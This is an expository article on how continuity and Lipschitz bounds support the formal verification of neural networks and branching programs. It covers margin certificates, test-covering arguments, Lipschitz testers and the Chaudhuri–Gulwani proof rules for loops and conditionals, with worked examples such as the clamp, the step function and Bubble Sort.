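# Continuity and Lipschitz bounds in the verification of neural networks and programs

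## What continuity means for programs and for networks

Formal verification proves that a system meets its specification on every input in some set, whereas testing checks only a sample. Engineers have applied it to ordinary programs for decades and, more recently, to neural networks, which are functions with many numerical parameters fitted to data. A common requirement for both is robustness, meaning that a small change to the input should not change the output much. Such changes can be accidental, as when a thermometer is off by a tenth of a degree, or deliberate, as when an attacker slightly alters an image. A proof of robustness has to cover every such change, and there are infinitely many.

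Two notions from mathematical analysis fit this requirement. A function is continuous if arbitrarily small changes to its input cause only arbitrarily small changes to its output. It is Lipschitz continuous if the change in its output is at most a fixed multiple of the change in its input. A standard neural network has both properties because of the parts it is built from. A program may have neither, because a change of a billionth of a degree can switch a condition such as "if the temperature is at least 30" from false to true, and the two branches can do entirely different things.

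### Distance, continuity and the Lipschitz constant

Calling a change small requires a measure of distance. For single numbers u and v, the distance is |u − v|. For lists of numbers, two of the several possible measures are common in this field. The Euclidean norm of a difference is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, while the maximum norm is its largest entry in absolute value. The points (0, 0) and (3, 4) are 5 apart in the Euclidean norm and 4 apart in the maximum norm. The gap can be much larger when there are many inputs. If every pixel of a 28-by-28 grey image brightens by 0.01, the image moves by 0.01 in the maximum norm but by 0.28 in the Euclidean norm, since there are 784 pixels and √784 = 28. A statement about how sensitive a function is therefore means little unless the reader knows which norm it uses. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and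 O'Riordan, 2026), a survey of the work on networks, uses the Euclidean norm by default. *Continuity and Robustness of Programs* (Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman, 2012) uses the maximum norm for arrays and treats arrays of different lengths as infinitely far apart.

A function f is continuous at x if, for every output tolerance ε > 0, there is a δ > 0 such that every input within δ of x has an output within ε of f(x). The definition doesn't limit how small δ may have to be, so someone whose sensor is accurate to 0.1 can't bound the resulting error in the output from continuity alone.

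The Lipschitz constant supplies the missing number. It is the smallest L such that

‖f(u) − f(v)‖ ≤ L · ‖u − v‖ for all inputs u and v,

where the double bars stand for the chosen norm. If L is 3, an error of 0.1 in the input moves the output by at most 0.3. A function with a finite L is automatically continuous, because δ = ε/L always works.

A continuous function need not be Lipschitz. The absolute value |x| has Lipschitz constant 1, because taking absolute values never moves two numbers further apart. The square x² is continuous everywhere but has no Lipschitz constant over the whole line. Since u² − v² = (u + v)(u − v), the output moves |u + v| times as far as the input, and that factor has no upper limit. The exponential e^x is also continuous with no Lipschitz constant over the whole line. Chaudhuri and colleagues use it to show that continuity is a weak definition of robustness, since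 a program that computes e^x can hugely amplify an error in its input.

The global Lipschitz constant covers all inputs, and a local Lipschitz constant covers a stated region around one input. A function with no global constant can still have a local one. Within distance 0.5 of x = 3, the square has local constant 7, and on the interval from 0 to 1, the exponential has local constant e, about 2.72. Each of these constants is the steepest slope on the interval. When a global constant exists, a local constant never exceeds it and is often far smaller. Even a continuous function may have no local constant on a given region. For example, √x is continuous on the interval from 0 to 1, but its slope grows without bound near 0, and a step from 0 to 0.0001 moves the output a hundred times as far as the input.

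The exact constant often takes too much computation to find, so a verifier (the tool or person constructing the proof) usually settles for a Lipschitz bound, which is any number known to be at least as large as the constant. For |x|, the numbers 1, 2 and 50 are all Lipschitz bounds, but only 1 is the Lipschitz constant. An analysis is sound if its bounds always contain the true behaviour, even if they are too wide. A sound analysis might return 50 for |x|, which is correct but nearly useless. An answer of 0.9 would be unsound, and any proof that relied on it would be invalid. Sampling cannot replace proof here because the largest ratio of output change to input change among a million random pairs may be smaller than the Lipschitz constant if the function is steepest between the samples.

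For a yes-or-no property such as continuity, an analysis is sound if it never certifies a discontinuous function, though it may fail to certify a continuous one. Chaudhuri and colleagues claim that their method is sound and acknowledge that it fails to certify some continuous programs. No sound, fully automatic method can avoid such failures for a general-purpose programming language.

### The parts of a network and the parts of a program

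Each layer of a feedforward network takes a list of numbers x and computes Wx + b, where W is a matrix of learned weights and b is a fixed list. It then applies the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, to each entry. ReLU(t) equals t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. The output of each layer is the input of the next. The last layer often leaves out the ReLU.

The norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it stretches any vector. The matrix that triples the first coordinate and halves the second has norm 3, because it stretches (1, 0) to (3, 0) and stretches no vector by a larger factor. The norm also depends on how distance is measured. A matrix that adds two numbers has norm 2 under the maximum norm on its input, since moving both numbers by 0.1 moves the sum by 0.2, and norm √2 under the Euclidean norm. The added list b shifts every output equally, so it cancels when one output is subtracted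 from another: (Wu + b) − (Wv + b) = W(u − v). The Lipschitz constant of the map from u to Wu + b is therefore exactly the norm of W.

The ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1. It preserves the distance between two positive numbers, maps any two negative numbers to 0, and brings a positive and a negative number closer together. Applying it to each entry of two lists therefore cannot increase the distance between them in either norm.

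Composing Lipschitz functions also gives a Lipschitz function. If the outputs of f move at most L times as far as its inputs, and those of g at most M times as far, then the outputs of g applied after f move at most L · M times as far as the inputs to f. Every feedforward ReLU network therefore has a finite Lipschitz bound, and its weights affect only how large that bound is.

Chaudhuri and colleagues represent ordinary imperative code with a small language that has assignments such as x := x/2, branches of the form "if B then P else Q", and loops of the form "while B do P". The state of a program is the list of values of its variables. The condition B, called a guard, decides which branch runs or whether a loop repeats. The guard boundary is the set of states at which an arbitrarily small change can flip the guard; for x ≥ 0 it is the single point x = 0. The control-flow path is the sequence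 of statements the program executes on a given input.

Expressions in this language consist of additions and multiplications, so each control-flow path computes a continuous function of real-valued inputs. That function need not be Lipschitz over all inputs, since the language allows assignments such as x := x · x. A program can be discontinuous only where a small change to the input makes it take a different path, so the states to inspect are those on the boundaries of the guards.

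### Parnas's claim and what complicates it

A well-known source of the view that software is discontinuous by nature is Parnas (1985), *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. In June 1985 David Parnas, a computer scientist and longtime consultant on United States defense projects, resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the planned shield against nuclear missiles. He sent eight short essays explaining why nobody could trust the software that the shield would need. He begins by contrasting software with the products of older branches of engineering. A system described by continuous functions, he wrote, "can contain no hidden surprises", because small changes in inputs always cause correspondingly small changes in outputs. Engineers can then analyse the system mathematically and test that its components stay within their normal operating range. Software has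 an enormous number of states and lacks the repetitive structure that lets engineers check computer hardware piece by piece. The functions that describe it "are not continuous functions", so the traditional mathematics of engineering does not help to verify it. Parnas called this a fundamental difference that better technology would not remove. He allowed that logic can handle discontinuous functions, but said the formulas it produced for real programs were often harder to understand than the programs.

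Parnas's wording conflates continuity with having a modest Lipschitz constant. Only the latter guarantees "correspondingly small" changes; e^x is continuous but has no Lipschitz constant over the reals. The other half of his contrast, about digital systems, also has a problem. Digital systems have discrete states, and every function on discrete data is technically continuous, because the only arbitrarily small change to an integer is no change at all. Chaudhuri and colleagues give the example "if x > 0 then x := x + 1 else skip", where "skip" means do nothing. Over the integers, this program has Lipschitz constant 2, because moving the input from 0 to 1 moves the output from 0 to 2, and this is the worst case. Over the reals, the same program has a jump at 0. Parnas's claim is best read as being about programs over the reals, or about discrete programs whose outputs can change greatly when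 an input changes by the smallest possible amount.

A program can branch and still compute a continuous function. Bubble Sort, for example, repeatedly compares neighbouring items and swaps them whenever the left one is larger. Yet Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that the function from a list to its sorted version has Lipschitz constant 1 in the maximum norm. Take the list (5, 4.8, 1), which sorts to (1, 4.8, 5), and move each item by at most 0.2 to get (4.8, 5, 1.1). The comparison between the first two items now comes out the other way, so the program takes a different path, but the result is (1.1, 4.8, 5), in which no item has moved by more than 0.1. When a small change to the input reverses a comparison, the two numbers being compared are nearly equal, so their order has little effect on the result.

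This does not refute Parnas, who was writing about whole battle-management systems. Chaudhuri and colleagues grant that complete software systems are rarely continuous. They argue that modules within such systems can be, and that a verifier can then treat those modules with the tools of mathematical analysis.

Networks also blur the contrast, because a ReLU is itself an if-statement, "if t > 0 then t else 0". A network with a thousand ReLUs has up to 2^1000 combinations of branches. Parnas called systems of this sort hybrid, and his example of a hybrid component was the diode, which lets current through in only one direction. He thought such systems tractable because they usually have few discrete states. A ReLU network has a huge number of states, but it still behaves well because the two branches of each ReLU agree where they meet. At t = 0 both give 0, so the function is continuous. The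 absolute value, written as "if x ≥ 0 then x else −x", is continuous for the same reason.

Every step of a standard network is Lipschitz by construction, so the whole network is Lipschitz too. Not all networks are standard in this sense, since some common layers have no global Lipschitz constant and some neural systems contain discontinuous operations. For a program, someone has to prove that the branches agree at each guard boundary, because the language does not enforce it. *Technical Perspective*, a commentary that *Communications of the ACM* published alongside the work of Chaudhuri and colleagues, similarly notes that a program obeys no physical law and can do something entirely different at any new value, although programmers in practice strive toward continuity.

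### The clamp and the step

Two small functions make the difference concrete. The clamp limits a number to the range from 0 to 1. As a network it is

ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

The first layer copies x into two entries, subtracts 1 from the second and applies the ReLU to both; the last layer subtracts the second entry from the first. For x = −2 this gives 0 − 0 = 0, for x = 0.4 it gives 0.4 − 0 = 0.4, and for x = 3 it gives 3 − 2 = 1. As a program the clamp is

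if 0 ≥ x then 0 else if x ≥ 1 then 1 else x.

The two forms compute the same function. Its global Lipschitz constant is 1, which is its slope between 0 and 1, and its local constant within distance 1 of x = 5 is 0, because the output there is always 1.

One can see that the network form is Lipschitz without working out what it computes, and changing its weights cannot make it discontinuous. For the program form, one has to check that neighbouring branches agree at the guard boundaries, x = 0 and x = 1. An edit to a branch can make the program discontinuous. For example, replacing the final x by x + 0.1 makes it jump by 0.1 at both boundaries.

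The step is the program "if x ≥ 0 then 1 else 0". Each branch is a constant function, with Lipschitz constant 0, but the whole program has no Lipschitz constant. The inputs 0 and −δ have outputs 1 apart however small δ is, so the ratio of output change to input change, 1/δ, grows without limit as δ shrinks. No feedforward ReLU network can compute the step exactly, but a network can come very close by feeding kx + 1 into the clamp for some large number k. Its output equals the step everywhere except between −1/k and 0, where it climbs from 0 to 1 with slope k. When k is a million, this network is still Lipschitz, but an input error of one millionth can change its output from 0 to 1.

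Both examples, and everything that follows, assume exact real arithmetic. Programs can compute discontinuous functions in this setting because it treats comparisons of reals as decidable, so a test such as x ≥ 0 always ends with the right answer. This is the model of Blum, Shub and Smale, as Braverman and Cook describe it in *Computing over the Reals* (2008). In computable analysis, a machine receives only approximations of x, to whatever accuracy it requests, and every computable real function is continuous. *On the Complexity of Real Functions* (Braverman, 2018) gives the step function as an example of a simple function that no such machine can compute.

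## How a Lipschitz constant extends one test to a whole region

On its own, testing a function at one input gives no information about its output at any other input. If the function has Lipschitz constant L, its output at every point within distance r of the tested input is within L · r of the tested output, so one test bounds the output at infinitely many inputs. Any upper bound on L can be used instead, but a looser bound guarantees a given output tolerance over a smaller region. For a neural network, computing such a bound usually starts from the weight matrices.

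### The margin certificate

An image classifier computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. The scores vary continuously with the image, but the output changes abruptly where the two highest scores tie. The margin, the gap between the two highest scores, measures how far the scores are from a tie. A Lipschitz bound converts the margin into a distance between images.

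Suppose L is a Lipschitz bound for the whole list of scores, in the Euclidean norm, and an attacker moves the input by a distance r. For a rival class to draw level, the top score must fall by some amount a and the rival's score must rise by some amount b, with a + b at least as large as the margin. The list of scores moves by at most L · r, so a² + b² ≤ L²r². Under that limit a + b is largest when a = b, and it then equals √2 · L · r. The answer therefore cannot change as long as

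r < margin / (√2 · L).

If the scores are 5, 3 and 1 and L is 4, the margin is 2 and the certified radius is 2/(√2 · 4), or about 0.354. A change of that size could move the list of scores by 1.414, just enough to bring the first two to 4 each. For an image with 784 pixels, a change within this radius could alter one pixel by just under 0.354, or every pixel by about 0.0126.

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) proved the formula in this form in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*. They also derived and tested a variant that bounds the difference between two scores directly, using the difference between the two classes' rows in the last weight matrix. For an ordinarily trained image classifier, the median certified radius was 0.012, whereas the median change that an attack algorithm needed to alter the answer was 0.97. The distance at which the answer first changes lies between the two. Most of the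 gap seems to come from the bound, which they estimated to be about 40 times the steepest slope they could find. When they trained the network to have large margins relative to its bound, the median certified radius rose to 1.02. Certificates of this type are still used, and the survey by Luo and colleagues gives them a central place.

Suppose a system answers "yes" when the clamp's output is above 0.5. At x = 0.9 the output is 0.4 above the threshold and the Lipschitz constant is 1, so the answer cannot change within a radius of 0.4. (There is no √2 here because the system has one output and a fixed threshold.) This radius is exact, since the answer changes at x = 0.5. The step has no Lipschitz constant, so the argument doesn't apply to it. The network that approximates the step with slope one million does have a constant, but at x = 5 the certified radius is only 0.5 divided by a million,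 while the nearest input with a different answer is slightly more than 5 away. A global constant reflects the steepest part of the function, so it makes the certified radius small even where the function is flat.

### Covering a region with tests

The margin certificate applies only to the neighbourhood of one input. To cover a whole region, a verifier can place tests so that their neighbourhoods leave no gaps. Suppose a function has Lipschitz constant 10 in the maximum norm, its specification requires outputs of at most 1, and every test returns at most 0.9. Each test then leaves a margin of at least 0.1, so it proves the specification within a radius of 0.1/10 = 0.01. On the interval from 0 to 1, fifty tests at 0.01, 0.03, 0.05 and so on up to 0.99 therefore prove the specification for every real number in the interval.

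With more inputs, each test covers a cube with sides of length 0.02, and each added input multiplies the number of cubes by 50. Five inputs need 50^5 tests, or 312.5 million. An image with 784 pixels needs 50^784 tests, a number with 1,332 digits.

If the verifier can use only L and the test results, no arrangement of tests avoids this growth. Suppose every test has returned 0 and some point p lies more than 0.01 from all the tested points. A cone-shaped bump centred on p with slope 10 can peak above 0.1 and still fall to 0 by the nearest tested point, so the results fit both the bump and the zero function. To rule out every such bump, the verifier has to cover the whole region with cubes, which takes at least 50^n cubes for n inputs.

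### Placing tests adaptively

Many functions are easier than this worst case, and a verifier can take advantage of that by using earlier results to choose where to test next. The classic method for functions of one input is named after Piyavskii and Shubert, who published it independently in 1972. To find the minimum of a function on an interval, the method tests both ends and draws a line of slope L downwards from each result towards the other. The function cannot go below either line, so the height at which they cross is a lower bound for the whole interval. The next test is at the crossing point, which splits the interval in two, and the same construction gives a lower bound for each part. As tests accumulate, the lines form a sawtooth below the function. The method always tests next at the lowest point of the sawtooth, and it stops when that point is close enough to the smallest value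 found so far.

For the clamp on the interval from 0 to 3, with L = 1, the tests at the ends return 0 and 1, and the lower-bound lines cross at x = 1 at a height of −1. A test at x = 1 returns 1, which raises the lowest crossing point to 0. Since the clamp equals 0 at x = 0, three tests are enough to establish the exact minimum. Establishing it to within 0.1 with evenly spaced tests would take fifteen. The method loses its advantage if the interval starts at −2 instead. The clamp is 0 from −2 to 0, so the lower bound between neighboring tests there dips below 0 by half the distance between them, and the search has to keep adding tests until neighboring ones are at most 0.2 apart.

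Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska (2018) applied this scheme to networks in *Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*. They search for the smallest and largest values of an output over a box of inputs. Since the network is continuous, every value in between also occurs, so these two extremes give the full range of outputs. The search uses the network only by evaluating it, and its running time depends mainly on the number of inputs that vary rather than on the number of neurons. On six networks with two inputs and up to 1,000 neurons, it took between 0.4 and 15.1 seconds on a laptop. Published timings for another tool, which encodes the network as a set of constraints, were as long as almost ten minutes on a more powerful machine.

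With several inputs, Ruan and colleagues nest the searches, so each test of the first input requires a complete search over the remaining inputs. If each search takes 50 tests, five inputs again take 50^5. Because of this growth, their image experiments varied only 8 of the 196 pixels. In one experiment, the network's confidence that an image showed a 0 stayed above 74% however those 8 pixels changed, so no such change could alter the answer. When the function is flat, an adaptive search still needs as many tests as the covering argument's worst case, because every test returns the same value and the results don't help choose the next test. Verifiers that split the input region into boxes face the same growth.

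The method also needs a valid L. To speed up the search, Ruan and colleagues suggest replacing L with the steepest slope between neighbouring tests, multiplied by a factor slightly above 1. They argue that this is safe because the estimate exceeds the true constant in the limit. But a search stops after finitely many tests, when the estimate may still be too small. The sawtooth may then lie above the function, and the reported minimum may be wrong.

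### Why tests alone cannot settle a branching program

For an arbitrary program, a verifier has no L to begin with. Consider

if x > 0.5 and 0.5 + w > x then 5 else clamp(x), with w = 10^−12.

This program agrees with the clamp except on an interval one trillionth wide, where it returns 5. The fifty evenly spaced tests all miss that interval, and a million random tests between 0 and 1 have about a one-in-a-million chance of hitting it. No finite set of tests can rule out such a program, because there is always an interval narrow enough to avoid all of them. Knowing that the program is continuous wouldn't help either, because replacing the two jumps with very steep ramps inside the same interval would leave the test results unchanged.

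A network can also contain a spike like this. To climb from about 0.5 to 5 and back within an interval one trillionth wide, it needs a slope of at least 9 trillion somewhere, so every sound Lipschitz bound computed from its weights will be at least that large. Such a bound shows that fifty tests are far too few. In the program, a guard creates the spike, and no number comparable to a weight limits how abrupt it is. A proof that the program has a modest Lipschitz constant would rule the spike out. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, one benefit of robust programs is that random tests are more likely to cover their behaviour, because it has no isolated peaks.

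### Testing a claimed Lipschitz constant

No finite number of tests can confirm a Lipschitz constant over the reals, but two tests are enough to refute a claimed constant L if their outputs differ by more than L times the distance between their inputs.

*Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* (Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues, 2025) presents an efficient way to search for steep places in a network. The method samples slopes at random inputs, takes more samples in the regions that look most promising, and returns the largest slope it finds, which is always a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. On networks small enough for an exact method, this bound tracked the true constant closely. On one larger network, an upper bound from another method was at least 356% higher than the largest sampled slope. The results on small networks suggest that most of that gap is due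 to the upper bound being too high, but only the upper bound can support a proof.

With a finite set of inputs, one could in principle test them all, so the question is how much a few tests can establish. Checking a claimed Lipschitz constant exactly is undecidable for functions given as general programs and NP-hard for functions given as circuits, which means that there is probably no efficient algorithm for circuits. Jha and Raskhodnikova (2011) therefore relaxed the problem in *Testing and Reconstruction of Lipschitz Functions with Applications to Data Privacy*. Their property tester always accepts a function with Lipschitz constant 1. With probability at least 2/3, it rejects any function that differs from every such function on at least a fraction ε of the inputs. It may accept or reject any other function.

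For functions of d bits, where the distance between two inputs is the number of bits in which they differ, the tester first samples some outputs and rejects if any two are more than d apart. It then picks random pairs of inputs that differ in one bit and rejects if any pair's outputs differ by more than 1. A function far from Lipschitz must violate this condition on many such pairs. Jha and Raskhodnikova prove this by repairing a function one bit position at a time, averaging the outputs of each violating pair, and showing that the repairs do not increase the total violation in other positions. With 20 bits, outputs of 0, 1 or 2, and ε = 0.01, a function far from Lipschitz must violate the condition on at least one pair in 4,000, and the tester examines at most 8,000 of the more than 10 million pairs.

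The tester treats the program as a black box, so it works however complicated the code is. But it can easily accept a version of the clamp with a spike at one input in a million, because changing that one output would make the function Lipschitz. This matters little if the inputs are random and an occasional failure is tolerable, but an attacker will look for that input.

A tester needs many more queries if it must also accept functions that are nearly Lipschitz. *Local Lipschitz Filters for Bounded-Range Functions with Applications to Arbitrary Real-Valued Functions* (2023) presents the first nontrivial tester of this kind for real-valued functions of d bits, and its query count grows roughly as 2 to the power √d.

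### Deciding statements about the reals up to a tolerance

Finitely many tests can also give a proof when a function has no Lipschitz constant. On the interval from 0 to 1, √x has none, but moving x by at most 0.01 never changes √x by more than 0.1, so the same fifty tests cover it. The covering argument requires only a rule that gives, for each output tolerance, an input distance that is small enough everywhere in the region. Mathematicians call this rule a modulus of continuity. For a function with Lipschitz constant L, this distance is the tolerance divided by L.

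Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *δ-Decidability over the Reals*, built a general decision procedure on this idea. They consider logical sentences about real numbers, such as "for every x between 0 and 1, f(x) > 0". Once the language includes addition, multiplication and sine, no algorithm can decide all such sentences exactly. Their algorithm takes a tolerance δ > 0 and a sentence whose variables all range over bounded intervals. It reports either that the sentence is true or that a stricter version, with every condition t > 0 replaced by t > δ, is false. If both are true, it may report either.

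The proof turns the sentence into one number. "For every x" becomes a minimum over x, "there exists" becomes a maximum, "and" becomes the smaller of two values, and "or" becomes the larger. In the example, the number is the minimum of f. If it is positive, the sentence is true. A computable real function has a computable modulus of continuity on any bounded closed box, so a machine can find the number to within δ/4. If the approximation is at least δ/2, the true number is positive. Otherwise the true number is below δ, and the stricter sentence is false. Without the tolerance, the method would fail when the number is exactly 0, because no approximation can distinguish 0 from a tiny positive value. The procedure always finishes, but it can be slow. With the exponential and the sine, the relaxed problem is NP-complete even for sentences that only assert that a suitable input exists.

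The step is not a computable function in this sense, but a logical formula can describe it: either x ≥ 0 and y = 1, or x < 0 and y = 0. Loosening each condition by δ makes both outputs acceptable when x is within δ of the guard boundary at 0. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) applies the method to systems that combine continuous motion with discrete switches. For a safety property, Gao and colleagues' algorithm either proves that the system is safe or finds that some perturbation of size δ would make it unsafe.

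## Proving that a branching program is continuous

Tests can miss a branch that runs only on a tiny interval, but a verifier that reads the program's text can find the guard that selects the branch and inspect its boundary. Loops make this harder because a loop evaluates its guard before every iteration, and a small change to the input can alter how many iterations run. Dick Hamlet, a software testing researcher who had argued in 2002 for applying notions of continuity to software, concluded that for programs with loops "it is not possible in practice to mechanically test for continuity".

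In *Continuity Analysis of Programs*, Chaudhuri, Gulwani and Lublinerman (2010) used proof instead of testing to show that programs are continuous. Their rules derive a program's continuity from the continuity of its parts, and they built a prototype tool that applies these rules. According to *Technical Perspective*, nobody had previously been able to reason automatically about the continuity of programs with loops.

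### Judgments and sequences

The rules derive statements called continuity judgments, which have the form

c ⊢ Cont(P, In, Out).

Here P is a piece of the program, c is a condition on the state before P runs, and In and Out are sets of variables. The judgment means that, in every state where c holds, the final value of each variable in Out depends continuously on the initial value of each variable in In. The judgment covers every state if c is "true", while a narrower condition allows it to hold for a program that is continuous only in some places. For the step, written as "if x ≥ 0 then x := 1 else x := 0", the judgment is correct when c is x ≠ 0 and incorrect when c is "true".

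Assignments and skip are always continuous, and any program is trivially continuous in its integer inputs.

A sequence P; Q is continuous wherever b holds if P is continuous wherever b holds, Q is continuous wherever c holds, and running P from a state satisfying b always ends in a state satisfying c. This last condition is the Hoare triple {b} P {c}, which standard program verifiers can check. For example, {x ≥ 0} x := x + 3 {x ≥ 3} is a valid triple, and the step function, which jumps at 0, is continuous at every x ≥ 3. Adding 3 and then applying the step function is therefore continuous at every starting value x ≥ 0.

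### The conditional rule

The method shows that "if b then P else Q" is continuous by proving that P and Q are each continuous and that they give the output variables the same values in every state on the boundary of b. These conditions are enough because, away from the boundary, a small enough change to the state doesn't change the value of the guard, so both runs take the same branch. On the boundary, a small change can switch the branch. Suppose P runs from a boundary state s and Q runs from a nearby state s′. Because Q is continuous, its result from s′ is close to its result from s, which equals the result of P from s.

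For a comparison of two real numbers, the method describes the boundary by replacing the inequality with an equality, so x > 2 becomes x = 2. The resulting formula holds at every boundary state but may also hold at others. For example, the program "if x · x ≥ 0 then 1 else 0" always returns 1, so it is continuous, but the rule cannot prove this because the formula x · x = 0 holds at x = 0, where the two branches give different values.

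The clamp, "if 0 ≥ x then 0 else if x ≥ 1 then 1 else x", needs the rule twice. The inner conditional has the boundary x = 1, where its branches return 1 and x, which are equal. The outer conditional has the boundary x = 0, where its first branch returns 0 and its second, the inner conditional, returns x, which is also 0. All the branches are continuous, so the clamp is continuous everywhere. For the step, the branches return 1 and 0 at the boundary x = 0, so the proof fails.

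The tool sends these comparisons to Z3, a solver for logical formulas about numbers and other data. For the inner conditional of the clamp, Z3 checks whether any x satisfies both x = 1 and x ≠ 1. For the step, it checks whether any x satisfies both x = 0 and 1 ≠ 0, and it can answer with x = 0. Neither formula contains an ε or a δ, because the rules have already dealt with all the small changes and Z3 only has to check whether two pieces of code do the same thing.

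### The loop rule

Suppose that a single run of a loop's body is continuous. A small change to the initial state then causes a small change to the state after one iteration, which causes a small change to the state after two iterations, and so on. This induction works as long as the original and the changed execution stop at the same time. They may not, as in the program

while x > 0 do x := x − 1.

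Starting from 1, the loop runs once and stops at 0, but starting from 1.001, it runs twice and stops at −0.999. Although the loop body is continuous, the extra iteration changes the result by almost 1.

The loop rule excludes such programs with a condition called synchronized termination. Whenever execution reaches the top of the loop in a state on the guard boundary, running the body must leave the relevant variables unchanged. The loop above fails this condition, since its guard boundary is x = 0 and its body turns 0 into −1. The loop "while x > 1 do x := 2 − x" meets it, since its guard boundary is x = 1 and its body leaves 1 unchanged. An execution that starts just above 1 runs one more iteration than an execution that starts at 1, but that iteration barely changes x. A loop controlled by an integer counter always meets the condition, because no small change can flip its guard.

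To apply the rule, the verifier chooses a set X of variables and shows that the body is continuous from X to X. Variables outside X can still cause trouble. Take the loop body

x := x + y; if x ≥ 0 then y := 1 else y := 0

and let X contain only x. In one iteration the new x depends continuously on the old x. But y can jump from 0 to 1, and the next iteration adds y to x. The rule therefore also requires that the final values of the variables in X do not depend on the initial values of any others.

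Bubble Sort passes all these checks. Two nested loops with integer counters i and j surround a single conditional, which swaps A[i] and A[i + 1] if A[i] > A[i + 1] and otherwise does nothing. On the guard boundary, A[i] = A[i + 1], and swapping two equal numbers changes nothing, so the branches agree on the array A and the counters. They don't agree on the temporary variable t that the swap uses, but the proof leaves t out of X, which is allowed because the program always overwrites t before reading it. The conditional is therefore continuous. Both loops are also continuous because their guards involve only integers.

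The rules use only local facts about the code, and this proof does not establish that Bubble Sort sorts. One could instead prove continuity from the mathematical properties of sorted lists, but that would require proving the algorithm correct first, and each algorithm would need a different argument.

A similar fact shows that the Bellman–Ford algorithm is continuous. The algorithm finds the shortest distance from a source to every other node in a network of weighted edges. It keeps an estimate d for each node and repeatedly applies the rule "if d[v] + G(v, w) < d[w] then d[w] := d[v] + G(v, w)", where G(v, w) is the length of the edge from v to w. On the boundary, the two sides of the comparison are equal, so the assignment would leave d[w] unchanged.

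### Dijkstra's algorithm and epoch induction

Dijkstra's algorithm solves the same problem by repeatedly taking the unfinished node with the smallest estimate, marking it as finished, and lowering its neighbours' estimates if a route through it is shorter. The final distances depend continuously on the edge lengths, but the loop rule cannot prove this.

Suppose roads of length 2 lead from the source to A and to B, a road of length 1 leads from A to C, and another of length 1 leads from B to D. Once the algorithm has processed the source, A and B are tied with an estimate of 2. If it processes A next, that iteration sets the estimate for C to 3 and leaves the estimate for D infinite. If the road to B is a billionth shorter, the algorithm processes B first, so the same iteration sets the estimate for D and leaves the estimate for C infinite. A single iteration is therefore discontinuous. After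 one more iteration, both executions have processed A and B, and all their estimates agree to within a billionth.

Epoch induction, a stronger rule from the 2010 paper, treats tied iterations as one step. In this example, the iterations for A and B form a group, or epoch, because both nodes have the estimate 2. A small change to the edge lengths can reorder the iterations within a group, but a small enough change cannot move a later iteration ahead of the group, because the later node's estimate is strictly larger. If the tied iterations lead to the same state in any order, each group as a whole is continuous, even though the two executions can differ partway through it, and the induction can proceed from group to group.

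The programmer sometimes has to tell the tool which loop iterations the rule should group together. If the proof needs a complicated loop invariant, a property that holds every time execution returns to the top of the loop, the programmer may have to supply that too. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore call the system "mostly automatic". They say heuristics could automate part of this work, but their tool did not use them.

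### From continuity to a Lipschitz constant

Continuity alone does not limit how much a sensor error can change a program's output. *Proving Programs Robust* (2011), by Chaudhuri, Gulwani, Sara Navidpour and colleagues, showed how to get such a bound. Its decomposition theorem states that K is a Lipschitz bound for a program exactly when the program is continuous and K is a Lipschitz bound on each control-flow path, restricted to the inputs that follow that path.

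The reason is easiest to see for a program with one real input. We can cut the interval between two inputs u and v wherever the program switches to another path. On each piece, the output changes by at most K times the length of the piece. Because the program is continuous, its output doesn't jump at the cuts, so the total change is at most K · |u − v|. This bound requires both continuity and a Lipschitz constant on each path. The step has Lipschitz constant 0 on each path but is discontinuous. The program "if x > 0 then x² else x" is continuous, but its first path has no Lipschitz constant.

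The theorem as printed applies to any set of inputs, but it does not hold for every set. If the step receives only inputs with |x| ≥ 1, it is continuous on that set and constant on each path, so the theorem would give it a Lipschitz bound of 0, but its outputs at −1 and 1 differ by 1. The theorem fails here because the straight line from −1 to 1 passes through inputs outside the set. It holds when the set contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, as the set of all real inputs does.

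To bound the slope of every path, the analysis computes Lipschitz matrices. A Lipschitz matrix has one row and one column for each variable, and the entry in row i and column j is an upper limit on how far the final value of variable i moves per unit of change in the initial value of variable j. For a program with one variable, the matrix is a single number. Consider

if x > 2 then x := x/2 else x := −5x + 11.

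The first branch has slope 1/2 and the second has slope −5, so their matrices are 1/2 and 5. The analysis can merge them by taking the larger entry, which is 5. Both branches return 1 at the boundary x = 2, so the program is continuous and 5 is a Lipschitz bound. This bound is exact because the program has slope −5 for inputs below 2.

The clamp's three paths have slopes 0, 0 and 1, which gives the exact Lipschitz constant, 1. The matrices give 0 for the step, so without the continuity check a verifier would conclude that the step never changes its output. A larger example from the 2011 paper sets z to −2x + y if x ≤ y and to 3y + x otherwise. The merged matrix limits the slope of z to 2 with respect to x and 3 with respect to y. These limits are correct for each path, but the program jumps by 5 at x = y = 1, where the two formulas give −1 and 4.

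Existing analyses could not easily supply these slopes. A common technique records linear inequalities that hold whichever branch runs. For "if x + y > 0 then z := x + y else z := −x − y", which computes |x + y|, the strongest inequalities it can record after the conditional are z ≥ x + y and z ≥ −x − y. These put no upper limit on z, so they allow any slope. The matrices record that the slope is 1 in the first branch and −1 in the second.

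For two statements in sequence, the analysis multiplies their matrices, as in the chain rule of calculus. The matrices hold absolute values, so effects with opposite signs add up instead of cancelling. For example, after "y := x; z := x − y", z is always 0. The analysis adds the direct effect of x on z, which is 1, to the effect through y, which is also 1, and gives a bound of 2.

The analysis assigns a loop that runs at most M times the M-th power of its body's matrix J. If the loop can stop early, this is sound only when higher powers of J are at least as large as lower ones. For example, if the body halves x and M is 10, the bound is about 0.001, but an execution that stops after one iteration has slope 1/2. Both papers therefore require every entry of J to be either 0 or at least 1, and allow the analysis to round entries up to satisfy this.

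That condition is not quite sufficient. For the body "x := y; y := 0", the matrix J has a 1 for the effect of y on x and zeros for the other effects between the two variables, so J² is all zeros. A loop that runs this body once or twice would get the bound 0, even though one iteration copies y into x. Requiring every diagonal entry of J to be at least 1 fixes the rule, and we can always raise smaller entries to 1. The shortest-path matrices below already meet this requirement.

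### Results on thirteen algorithms

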